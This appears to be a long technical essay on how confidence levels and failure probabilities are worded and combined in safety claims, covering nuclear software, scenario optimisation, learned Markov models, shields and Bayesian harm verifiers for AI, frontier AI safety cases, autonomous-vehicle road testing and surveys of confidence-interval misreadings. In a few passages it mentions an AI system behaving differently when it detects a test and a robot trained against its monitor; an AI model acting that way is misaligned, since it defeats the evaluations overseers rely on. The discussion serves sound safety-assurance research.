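Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive the same limit for safety cases, documents that cite evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use. They write it as x + y − xy, where y is the claimed failure probability and x is an expert's doubt about the claim. Setting x = 1−q and y = β gives the formula above. Their probabilities are degrees of belief, so replacing x with δ requires a reason to set q = 1−δ.

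Bloomfield and colleagues' limit is demanding because the doubt and the claimed failure probability must both be smaller than the target. To support a failure probability of one in 1,000, an expert could claim one in 10,000 with 99.91% confidence. For a target of one in 100,000, the required confidence is above 99.999%. They doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

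The formula assumes that a system is certain to fail if the claim about it is wrong, which is usually too pessimistic. If the engineer can justify believing that the failure probability is never more than 100 times β, the 5.1% falls to 0.6%. This is still six times β, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a limit is harder to defend.

Even with a less extreme assumption about the doubt, the average failure probability can be much higher than the most likely value. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an expert who thinks a failure probability is most likely 0.003 but could be many times higher. The expert is 67% confident that it is below 0.01, yet the average over the expert's beliefs is 0.01, more than three times the most likely value. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 safety experts to judge a nuclear safety function. Three doubted it and gave it a very high failure probability.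 The others were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but the resulting average was again 0.01.

### Reducing the doubt with successful operation

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how the question arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B. The reactor's emergency shutdown software was allowed to fail in at most one in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000, after a review found that the plant would still be safe enough. At one stage people seemed to argue that they could treat this figure as the true one because it was so cautious. Bishop and colleagues ask how such an argument should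 account for the remaining doubt.

They find that the doubt matters much less once the system has operated without failures. The table shows the highest possible probability of failure on the next demand, for an expert who starts with some confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0005.

| Demands without a failure | Initial confidence 90% | Initial confidence 95% | Initial confidence 99% |
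|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

For an expert with 95% confidence, the worst case before any demands is a 5% chance that the system always fails. A single success rules this out, because such a system would fail on the first demand. A system that fails in 2% of demands could survive longer, but it would raise the average failure probability less. An engineer can use the same method for a learned model by treating β as the claim and q as the initial confidence. The successful runs have to be new, because runs that already went into q would be counted twice.

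The limit never falls below 0.0005, however long the system works, because the expert hasn't specified how the probability is spread below that value. It can fall further if the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults. With 95% initial confidence in the claim and a 50% probability of no faults, the limit falls to 0.00024 after 500 successful demands.

Bishop and colleagues also warn against using the limit for one demand to calculate the chance of surviving many. If the robot with β = 0.001 and q = 0.95 makes ten runs, the set either contains P* for all ten or misses it for all ten, so the 5% doubt about the set should be counted only once. The correct limit on the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰, or 5.9%. Treating the runs as independent, with a 5.1% failure probability each, would give 41%.

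### Making δ very small

An engineer who wants to avoid these problems can choose a much smaller δ. The number of observations needed for a Hoeffding interval of a given width is proportional to ln(2/δ). Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion multiplies that number by 5.8, so the robot would need 1,161 moves instead of 200. With only 200 moves, the upper limit on its slip rate would rise from 0.126 to 0.261, and β for the three moves beside the stairwell would rise from 0.33 to 0.60.

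The required number of trials also grows slowly as δ shrinks for a robot that never fails. To support a failure rate below 0.001, the exact bound requires 2,995 successful trials at δ = 0.05, 4,603 at δ = 0.01, and 20,713 at δ = one in a billion. For δ = 0.01, Bishop and colleagues give 4,602 and say that this leaves a 1% probability of a higher failure rate. Their figure and wording fit a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which needs one trial fewer than the confidence bound.

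In the scenario approach, the argument for a tiny δ is well established. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the required number of samples as

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + d)

where ε is the fraction of situations in which the design may fail, and d is the number of quantities that the designer optimises. (They write β for the error rate called δ here.) In one example, they design a device to suppress noise in a system whose parameters are only partly known. It has two adjustable settings, and the designer also optimises a limit on the remaining noise, so d is 3. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives these sample sizes:

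| δ | Samples required |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,200 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,206 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9,811 |

Campi and colleagues use 5,206 samples to guarantee that the noise stays below the calculated limit for all but at most 1% of the possible systems. They describe this guarantee as holding "in practice with probability 1". The 1% still applies, because a tiny δ removes only the doubt about whether the samples were representative.

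Other papers make the same argument. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* uses the term "practical certainty" and reports that confidence parameters as low as 10⁻¹² are common. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents a software toolbox for the method, gives 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) calls the parameter "inexpensive to tighten". In a test with 25,000 samples, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) reports that raising the confidence level from 0.975 to 0.9999 reduced the lower bound only from 0.733 to 0.73271.

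The main practical obstacle is computing time, since every sample adds a constraint to the optimisation problem. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* notes that this can be a serious problem for semidefinite programs, which place constraints on whole matrices, when there are many thousands of constraints.

A tiny δ also makes the choice of prior much less important. For any prior, the posterior probability that the set misses P* is at most δ when averaged over the datasets expected under that prior. This probability can therefore exceed t in at most a fraction δ/t of datasets, since otherwise the average would be too high. With δ = 0.05, it can be about 30% in up to 17% of datasets. In the factory where 90% of robots are flawed, it is that high in 12% of datasets. With δ at one in a billion, it can exceed 0.1% in at most one dataset in a million.

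A smaller δ helps just as much in the certification example. If the authority uses δ = 10⁻⁹ and collects enough data for half of the safe robots to pass, at most one certificate in 125 million is wrong, even when 800 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe. A δ of 0.0066 is already small enough to make the misreading harmless, because at most 5% of certificates are then wrong.

δ is a probability given the sampling assumptions, so it cannot measure doubt about them. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about risk calculations in general. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the assumptions are wrong, that chance is ten million times larger than a δ of one in a billion. This limitation matters more when the samples are field observations, as in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021), than when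 a computer draws them at random.

### Combining several components

Suppose a robot has ten components, each with a learned model and a 95% confidence set. By the union bound, the probability that sampling produces ten sets that all contain their true models is at least 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50%. With twenty components, this lower bound is zero, which is uninformative. To get 95% for all ten together, the engineer has to use an error rate of 0.005 for each, which takes 1.6 times as much data to keep the Hoeffding intervals the same width.

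Large models therefore need a tiny error rate for each interval to reach an ordinary overall confidence level. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) extends guarantees for single transitions to the whole interval model, which can have hundreds of millions of transitions. If a model had 100 million separate intervals, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ for each would give an overall confidence level of 99%.

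When several guarantees each have a confidence level and an inner probability, an engineer who combines them has to account for both. *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (2022) examines 25 performance measures of systems that change state at random times. Analysing each measure separately requires 99.96% confidence per measure to get 99% for all 25. The 25 inner probabilities also have to be combined, which drastically lowers the final probability bound. A method that analyses all the measures together avoids both steps. With 100 samples, it gave a lower bound of 84.8% at 99% confidence.

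Tightening the inner layer usually takes more samples than tightening the outer one. In the corridor simulation of Mestres and colleagues, 113 samples guarantee only a 12% chance of completing 20 steps. To guarantee a 99% chance of completing all 20 steps, with 99% confidence, the outer error rate has to fall from 0.01 to 0.0005 per step, which alone would raise the number of samples to 173. The inner failure rate also has to fall, from 0.1 to about 0.0005, which brings the total to about 34,000.

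Multiplying the confidence levels of the ten components gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, rather than the 50% obtained by subtracting the sum of their error rates from 100%. As a statement about coverage, the 60% is correct if each set depends only on its own dataset and the datasets are independent, but multiplying is not justified when the sets share data. Mestres and colleagues use the same samples at all 20 steps, so an unrepresentative sample can cause errors at several steps at once, and they add the outer error rates.

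Having independent datasets does not always justify multiplying confidence levels. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) considers a decision that has to satisfy several criteria, each with its own independent dataset. Every dataset influences the decision, so an unusual dataset for one criterion can change the risk under another. The proof derives a guarantee for one criterion at a time while holding the other datasets fixed, then averages over those datasets and adds the error rates for all the criteria.

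Even when 60% is the correct coverage figure, it is not the probability that these ten sets are all correct. The engineer needs credences to calculate that probability, and credences can depend on each other even when the datasets do not. Suppose two robots come from the same factory batch, and that every robot is flawed in half of all batches and sound in the other half. As before, a flawed robot fails in 15% of runs and a sound one in 1%. If each robot completes 20 trials without a failure, the credence that it is sound, based on its own trials alone, is 0.955. The credence that both are sound is 0.998, because all 40 trials are evidence about the same batch. Multiplying the two separate credences would wrongly give 0.91.

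The product can also be too high. If the engineer knows that exactly one of two robots received a flawed part, and both complete 20 trials, each has a 50% probability of being sound. Multiplying gives 25%, but the probability that both are sound is zero.

Adding the doubts is safe in either case. If a mission fails only when at least one component fails, then

probability that the mission fails ≤ sum of the β values + sum of the (1−q) values

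With ten components, β = 0.001 and q = 0.95 for each, this gives 1% + 50%, or 51%. Raising each q to 0.995 lowers the total to 6%. The formula holds for any dependence between the components, but the engineer must still be able to justify each q as a credence.

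## Checking confidence figures in published safety claims for AI systems

An auditor who finds "95% confidence" in a safety document can ask which quantities vary, which stay fixed, and whether the summary overstates the theorem or calculation behind it. In recent papers, an auditor asking these questions would mostly find loose wording. None of the papers discussed below reports an unsafe deployment traced to a misread δ. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because the models learned from data in these papers were tested on simulated benchmarks.

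### Papers on learned models

The most common shorthand makes the true model the subject of the sentence. In a lemma about Markov decision processes (MDPs), *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with probability at least 1−δ/2, "the true MDP M lies in" the confidence set in every phase of learning. As with the similar proposition by Suilen and colleagues, only the proof makes clear that the data vary and the true process stays fixed.

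*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) has clearer wording because the subject of its probability statement is the certificate, which is what varies. It defines a learning algorithm as one that produces a "random sequence" of certificates for a policy, and requires that, after enough steps, the current certificate be correct with probability at least 1−δ.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) word their confidence statements in several ways in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They build a shield, a mechanism that stops a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. They enclose the unknown transition probabilities in Clopper–Pearson intervals and calculate a worst-case failure probability for each state. The agent starts with a budget for the probability of breaking its safety rule. At each step, the shield allows only choices that keep the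 worst-case expected budget at the next step within the current one.

| Part of the paper | Claim | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, next-to-last sentence | Shields that, "with high confidence, guarantee safety" | Mentioned without a number |
| Abstract, last sentence | Shields "guarantee safety in unknown MDPs" | Missing |
| Introduction | The learned set contains the true model with "confidence probability" δ | Stated, but δ is the confidence level instead of the error rate |
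| Learning method | Pr[true model in the set] ≥ 1 − ψτ, for ψ transitions with an error rate of τ each | Stated |
| Soundness theorem | Every policy that the shield allows is safe on the true system | Missing, because the theorem assumes that the set contains the true model |

The formula in the fourth row is a coverage statement, and the theorem is correct given its assumption. Just before the theorem, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that the assumption holds "in practice" with probability at least 1 − ψτ. This is correct as a statement about the method. At a level of 0.95, at least 95% of datasets lead to a safe shield. But the sentence follows the words "we have learned", so someone who has already built a shield may read it as a probability about that shield. The last sentence of the abstract goes further and omits the possibility of failure.

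The figure of 0.95 also depends on an assumption about transitions that never appear in the data. Clopper–Pearson intervals can't rule out such transitions, however many samples there are, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has at least some minimum probability. Under the second assumption, the 0.95 doesn't cover dangerous transitions that are rarer than the minimum, and the 0.05 error rate has to be divided among all conceivable transitions. A system with 100 states and 5 actions has 50,000 of these, so each gets an error rate of one in a million.

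Their experiments test the safety of the shields more than the confidence level. They report that the robust shields met the required safety probability, based on 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds. Even if none of the 45 episodes had a violation, the exact 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 6.4%. Three seeds give at most three datasets, and a method that failed on half of all datasets would still succeed on all three one time in eight. The experiments do show why the intervals matter, since shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often missed the safety requirement when there were few samples.

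Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, put the confidence level inside the theorem. They study systems made of several components, such as a network of machines that can each fail. Writing β for the error rate called δ here, they prove

Pr [ true value of the learned policy ≥ calculated value ] ≥ 1 − β

They then explain that, with probability at least 1−β, the learned policy performs at least as well as calculated in every state. This shorthand is harmless because "the learned policy" can mean whatever policy the method produces. They also use a confidence level of 0.9999 in their experiments. At that level, whatever prior someone holds, the probability under that prior of getting a dataset that puts the posterior probability of a miss above 1% is at most 1%.

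Schnitzer and colleagues' use of the word "anytime" is more of a problem. They describe a guarantee that holds after any number of interactions, but elsewhere they refer to "any fixed number of samples", and only the second description fits their intervals. An engineer who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs a guarantee that covers all the checks together. If each check has an error rate of 0.0001, the union bound limits the total error rate to 1% over 100 checks, but it gives no guarantee if the engineer checks after each of a million recorded runs. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* handles this correctly by including the model updates in its union bound.

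Schnitzer and colleagues' data collection raises the same issue. They choose actions that look best under the most favourable model in the current set, so earlier outcomes influence how often the system tries each action. They state that the guarantee holds under any sampling strategy, but an interval designed for a fixed number of trials may not stay valid when the outcomes affect that number.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* has a clearer example of a claim that changes between its definition and its explanation. It defines a policy certificate as an upper bound, calculated after each episode, on how far the current policy falls short of the best one. By definition, the bound holds with probability at least 1−δ. The explanation beneath the definition omits this probability and describes the current policy as within the bound "right now". It then recommends deploying the policy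 once the bound is small enough.

If the 1−δ applies to each episode separately, someone who watches for 100 episodes and deploys at the first small value could have up to a 100δ chance of relying on a false certificate. Deploying at the first small value is sound if, with probability at least 1−δ, all the certificates are correct. Even then, as with certified robots, the guarantee doesn't limit the share of approved policies that fall too far short of the best one. A policy close to the best one may also be unsafe, because every available policy may be dangerous.

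In the abstract of their paper on interval models, Bahmani and colleagues claim "probabilistic guarantees" for models learned from samples, but none of their theorems contains a confidence level. An auditor would have to look for it in the two earlier papers they cite for the learning step. One theorem in their appendix also needs a probability. It states that engineers working with linear systems can choose the number of samples so that no interval for a possible transition begins at zero. But a transition with a probability of 0.001 has a 0.7% chance of never appearing in 5,000 trials, and its Clopper–Pearson interval would then begin at zero. No fixed number of samples eliminates that chance, and their faster verification method relies on the absence of such intervals.

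*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, contains a similar simplification. It describes conformal prediction as taking the ninety-fifth percentile of past prediction errors as a margin, which contains the true outcome "in ninety-five percent of later cases". With 20 past errors, the ninety-fifth percentile is the 19th smallest, and the margin contains the true outcome in 19/21, or about 90%, of later cases on average. Using the largest error raises the average to 95%, but about one in 20 sets of past errors still gives a margin that works for fewer than 86% of later cases. Wan and colleagues state that the cases must be exchangeable, and warn that training a robot against the monitor breaks this condition.

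### AI with guarantees relative to a world model

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from robots and games to general AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers give such systems a quantitative safety guarantee with three components: a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss serious failures and a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

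The name "guaranteed safe" leaves out the essential qualifier "relative to the world model". Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to account for both Bayesian uncertainty, which people can express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which they have no probabilities. Their definition therefore allows a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models.

A safety claim depends on whether it uses a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models. A proof for a single model holds if that model is right. A proof for a set of models holds if the set contains the right one. When engineers learn the set from data, they also have to report its coverage. A distribution over models gives a probability that depends on the prior. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges to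 a valid bound as computing power increases. With finite computing power, the estimate may be too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the missing confidence makes a large difference. If two redundant components each have a failure rate of at most 1/n, and they fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². For n = 1,000, that is one in a million. Suppose an engineer has a credence of only 0.95 in each limit, and either component might be certain to fail if its limit is wrong. If errors in the two limits are independent, the probability that both components fail could be as high as 0.26%. If both limits rest on the same mistaken assumption, it could be 5%.

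*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) criticises model-based proofs as too conservative for complex machines such as autonomous vehicles. It proposes using statistical methods to prove that the failure rate is below a threshold θ. The paper mentions a confidence interval for the failure rate when describing ordinary testing in simulation, but its formula for "provable probabilistic safety" has no confidence level. The formula states that the system and its environment logically imply that the failure rate is below θ.

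A finite number of random tests can show that a failure rate is below θ only at some confidence level 1−δ, not with certainty, so an auditor should ask for δ as well as θ. For example, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft. To show by testing alone that an aircraft meets this threshold at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure. For δ = 10⁻⁹, they would need almost 21 billion.

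### The Bayesian harm bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how a verifier could work when nobody knows the right world model. The verifier would run alongside an AI system and reject any action whose probability of harm might be too high. It starts with a prior over theories of how the world works and updates that prior with data. It then looks for a plausible theory under which the proposed action has a high probability of harm.

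The theories are like members of a committee, one of whom is right. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. Taking the most pessimistic prediction is safe, but it gives far-fetched theories as much influence as well-supported ones. The verifier therefore considers how plausible each theory is.

In the factory example, one theory is that the robot is flawed and fails in 15% of runs, and the other is that it is sound and fails in 1%. If both theories have equal prior probability, the posterior probability of a flaw after 20 trials without a failure is 4.5%.

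| Method | Failure probability for the next run |
|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 1.6% |
| Cautious theory, for independent data | 1% |
| Most pessimistic theory still retained, at δ = 0.05 | 15% |

For independent data, Bengio and colleagues select the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The product is 0.045 × 0.15 = 0.0068 for a flawed robot and 0.955 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for a sound one, so the method selects the theory that the robot is sound and uses its prediction of 1%. If the robot is flawed, this figure is 15 times too low. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which guarantees a valid bound only after an unspecified number of observations.

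When the data may depend on one another, a different kind of bound holds with probability at least 1−δ, because the posterior probability of the true theory rarely falls far below its prior. If we divide the true theory's prior by its posterior and average the result over the datasets that the theory could produce, we get at most 1. The ratio can therefore exceed 1/δ in at most a fraction δ of datasets. A verifier that retains every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior will retain the true theory in at least a fraction 1−δ of datasets. Whenever it does, the highest failure probability among the retained theories is a valid bound.

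In the example, with δ = 0.05, the verifier keeps a theory until its posterior falls below 0.025. The posterior probability of a flaw is still 0.045, so the bound is 15%. Five more clean trials would lower that probability to 0.022 and reduce the bound to 1%.

The 1−δ in this result is a coverage probability, because the true theory stays fixed while the data vary. The verifier uses posterior probabilities to select which theories to retain, but the retained theories form a confidence set, and taking the worst prediction among them is robust verification. A reader who sees "Bayesian" in the title could easily mistake 1−δ for a posterior probability.

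Bengio and colleagues state in their introduction that the bounds "only hold with some probability". They also state that the true theory must have a prior probability above zero. A prior spread over many theories is more likely to meet this condition, but it makes the verifier more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, the verifier would retain any theory with a posterior of at least one in 20 million. A single far-fetched theory could then block almost every action. The theorems also assume exact posterior probabilities, which a practical system would have to approximate.

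*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites this work in its proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations instead of pursuing goals and could check the actions of other AI systems. Work on smaller world models has also continued. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-wrote the shielding paper and the paper on factored systems. Both papers acknowledge funding from ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when he proposed the guaranteed-safe approach. Their test problems include a Pac-Man game and a drone model with 262,144 states, but a world model for a general AI system would have to cover far more.

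### Numerical confidence in safety cases

A developer may argue in a safety case that a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models, cannot cause a certain kind of harm. For cyber attacks, the argument could consist of three claims: the system fails a set of test tasks, any system capable of a serious attack would pass them, and the testers brought out the system's full abilities.

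If the system fails all 59 attempts at the test tasks, the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 5%. Only the outcomes of the attempts vary in this calculation, while the choice of tasks and the testers' skill stay fixed. The 95% therefore applies only to the first claim. If experts have 90% confidence in each of the other two, and can justify using 0.95 as a credence for the first, their doubts add up to 25%. Their confidence in the whole argument should then be at least 75%, but the calculation doesn't support 95%.

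In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to assign such numbers to a cyber argument. They found confidence difficult to quantify, although the attempt could help developers improve the safety case. For the argument's basic claims, they propose a Delphi procedure in which a panel of language models make estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Like the figures of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, the results are degrees of belief and have no coverage guarantee, so a reader needs evidence that the panel's past estimates were accurate.

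A safety case can easily use "confidence" for both degrees of belief and coverage levels, because researchers draw on both traditions. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on frontier AI safety cases, cites both a template for cyber inability arguments and the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. A developer should therefore label each figure as a coverage guarantee or a degree of belief before combining the figures.

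### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

Road testing is the simplest case of a learned failure rate because it has only one unknown. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the American rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−0.0000000109·n), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

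If the fleet completes the 275 million miles without a death, the makers can claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. The confidence figure accounts for chance variation in the number of deaths over that distance. A fleet slightly more dangerous than human drivers would pass the test about 5% of the time. As with certified robots, this 5% is not the probability that a fleet that passes is more dangerous than human drivers.

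Zhao, Strigini and colleagues responded in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that such calculations ignore what engineers know before testing begins. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which extends the approach that Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues developed for nuclear software. The assessor states a belief such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". The method then finds the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior consistent with this belief.

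The least favourable prior puts 90% of its weight at exactly a hundredth of the human rate, the highest value consistent with the stated belief. The other 10% goes just above the human rate, because miles without a death are the weakest evidence against an unsafe vehicle whose rate is close to the limit. If θ is the prior confidence, ε is a hundredth of the human rate and p is the human rate, then after n miles without a death

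lowest posterior confidence = θe^(−εn) / ( θe^(−εn) + (1−θ)e^(−pn) )

For Kalra and Paddock's target, the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence θ | Lowest posterior confidence after 275 million miles without a death | Miles without a death needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 699 million |
| 10% | 68% | 476 million |
| 50% | 95% | 273 million |
| 90% | 99.4% | 69 million |

Someone who begins with 50% confidence ends up close to Kalra and Paddock's result. A sceptic who begins with 10% can justify only 68% confidence after the same test. Strong earlier evidence reduces the required test distance by three quarters.

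The formula also applies to a claim by Dalrymple and colleagues that if a vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate "probably is less than one in a million miles". The confidence level for this claim is only 63%, and 95% would require about three million miles. If the assessor was initially 50% confident that the failure rate was at most one in 100 million miles, the lowest posterior confidence in the claim is 73%, so "probably" is justified. With an initial confidence of 10%, that figure falls to 23%. They limit the claim to the same operating conditions and note that it could fail if people started driving more aggressively around autonomous vehicles.

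Conservative Bayesian inference uses a worst-case prior in which the death rate is either exactly a hundredth of the human rate or just above the human rate. This prior doesn't have to be believable, because it serves only to calculate a lower limit. An assessor who can defend further beliefs will get a higher limit. The initial 90% is harder to justify. If it comes from earlier road tests, the assessor can't count those miles again in n.

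The miles must also come from the vehicle that the company plans to deploy. Developers update the software during testing, and a new version may have a different failure rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore also analysed 51 months of records from Waymo's road tests to see how the rate of takeovers by human drivers changed over time. If an assessor wants to combine miles from different versions, the safety case needs an argument that the older miles are still evidence about the current version.

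## How confidence intervals are misread and how to word them

Surveys suggest that many readers misinterpret confidence intervals, so loose wording in a technical paper can mislead them. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies, published between 1963 and 2024, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. The studies had more than 15,000 participants in total. About 12 of the studies, with over 5,700 participants, dealt with confidence intervals. A common error was to believe that a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Lytsy and colleagues did not calculate an overall error rate because the questions and groups differed between studies.

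### A questionnaire with six false statements

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) contains a questionnaire that several later surveys reuse. In the questionnaire, a fictitious Professor Bumbledorf runs an experiment and reports that the 95% confidence interval for the mean ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants marked six statements as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. They were told that all, several or none of them might be correct. Hoekstra and colleagues regarded all six as false.

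The first-year students were studying psychology in Amsterdam and had not yet been taught statistical inference. The master's students, also in Amsterdam, had studied it for three years. The researchers were PhD students and staff at three Dutch psychology departments. The table shows how many in each group marked each statement as true.

| Statement (shortened) | First-year students (442) | Master's students (34) | Researchers (118) |
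|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| 2. The probability that the true mean equals 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| 3. The hypothesis that the true mean equals 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| 4. The true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| 5. We can be 95% confident that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
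| 6. In repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The three groups total 594 people. Other publications give 562, which leaves out the master's students, or 596, which includes two researchers whose answers Hoekstra and colleagues discarded.

Statement 4 is the misreading itself, and 59% of the researchers accepted it. Statement 6 resembles the correct definition but treats the interval as fixed and the true mean as varying. In repeated experiments the intervals would vary, and 95% of them would contain the true mean, which stays the same.

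On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements and the first-year students 3.51. Only three researchers (3%), eight first-year students (2%) and no master's students rejected all six. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would reject all six 1.6% of the time. The researchers therefore did about as badly as people guessing, but the scores don't show that each of them held a definite wrong belief.

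Surveys in China gave similar results. Lytsy and colleagues report that 91–94% of the 1,479 scientists with various backgrounds surveyed by Lyu and co-authors (2020) accepted at least one false statement about confidence intervals, depending on whether the interval in the question corresponded to a statistically significant result. *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference* (Lyu, Peng and Hu, 2018) reports a figure of about 90% from an earlier survey of 362 students and researchers. These percentages are less informative than the rates for single statements because they count a person who accepted one false statement the same as a person who accepted all of them.

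Some surveys had mistakes in their answer keys. In a study of 153 medical residents in Greece, the answer marked as most correct was that the true relative risk had a 95% likelihood of lying between the two limits. A study of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students found that only 22.9% answered a question about confidence intervals correctly, but the answer it counted as correct described the interval as the range where the true mean is likely to be. Lytsy and colleagues dispute both keys. A high score on such questions could mean that participants shared the misreading in the key.

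Another common error is to expect about 95% of future sample means to fall within the original 95% interval. Many of the roughly 740 researchers in two studies made this error. The correct figure is about 83%, because the original mean and the new one both vary by chance. When an engineer repeats a robot's 200 moves to check whether the robot has changed, the new slip frequency will fall outside a standard 95% interval from the old data about one time in six even if nothing has changed.

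### Objections to the questionnaire

Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected in 2015 that participants might have interpreted the first five statements in acceptable ways. They argued that "probability" has several common meanings, and proposed a reading of statement 4 that makes it true. For the robot with 6 slips in 200 moves, that reading would be "If this is one of the datasets in which the observed slip frequency is within 0.096 of the true rate, then the true rate lies in [0, 0.126]."

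Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that this reading is true but uninformative. The interval contains the true rate exactly when the observed frequency is close enough to that rate, so the sentence amounts to "if the interval contains the true rate, then it contains the true rate". The only other information is that this condition holds in at least 95% of datasets, which is the interval's coverage.

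Miller and Ulrich had a better argument for statement 5. They pointed out that well-known statisticians write "95% confident", and took the phrase to mean that a statement comes from a population of statements, 95% of which are accurate, when nothing else is known about this one. Morey and colleagues replied that more is often known. In their example, ten measurements with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21 give the professor's interval of [0.1, 0.4]. If we then learn from a reliable source that the true standard deviation is 0.15, the interval is unusually wide, and 99.8% of such intervals contain the true mean. To show that the difficulty does not depend on what "probability" or "confidence" means, they used a made-up word, "bunkiness", and noted that the same interval would have both 95% and 99.8% bunkiness.

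They also checked the textbooks that Miller and Ulrich cited. One by Morris DeGroot did use "with confidence 0.95" in its second edition. The fourth edition, which he wrote with Mark Schervish, drops the sentence and warns that such an interpretation "is not safe in general".

The questionnaire did not tell participants how the professor had calculated the interval. If they knew nothing else, 0.95 might have been a reasonable credence for some kinds of interval, but it did not follow logically from the professor's report. Statement 4 is therefore false by the questionnaire's definition. Statement 5 is harder to mark, because "95% confident" may be just a conventional way to state the confidence level.

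García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, raised different objections. Participants had to answer every question, so people who had never heard of confidence intervals had to guess, and their guesses counted as misinterpretations. Statement 3 is arguably true regardless of the interval, because a mean is hardly ever exactly 0. All six statements were supposed to be false, so the survey could not distinguish people who misunderstood intervals from people who tended to agree with everything.

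They gave the six statements to 313 first-year students and 158 master's students in Madrid, and added two that they considered correct. One was that the mean has a 0.95 probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4. The other was that the data are compatible with a mean in that range.

The first-year students accepted the supposedly correct and incorrect statements equally often, about 65% of the time, which supports the objection about guessing. The 58% of first-year students in Amsterdam who accepted "95% probability" had never learned the definition, so they can't have misremembered it. But their answers suggest that the sentence sounds right to people without training, which matters when a company publishes a safety figure for the general public.

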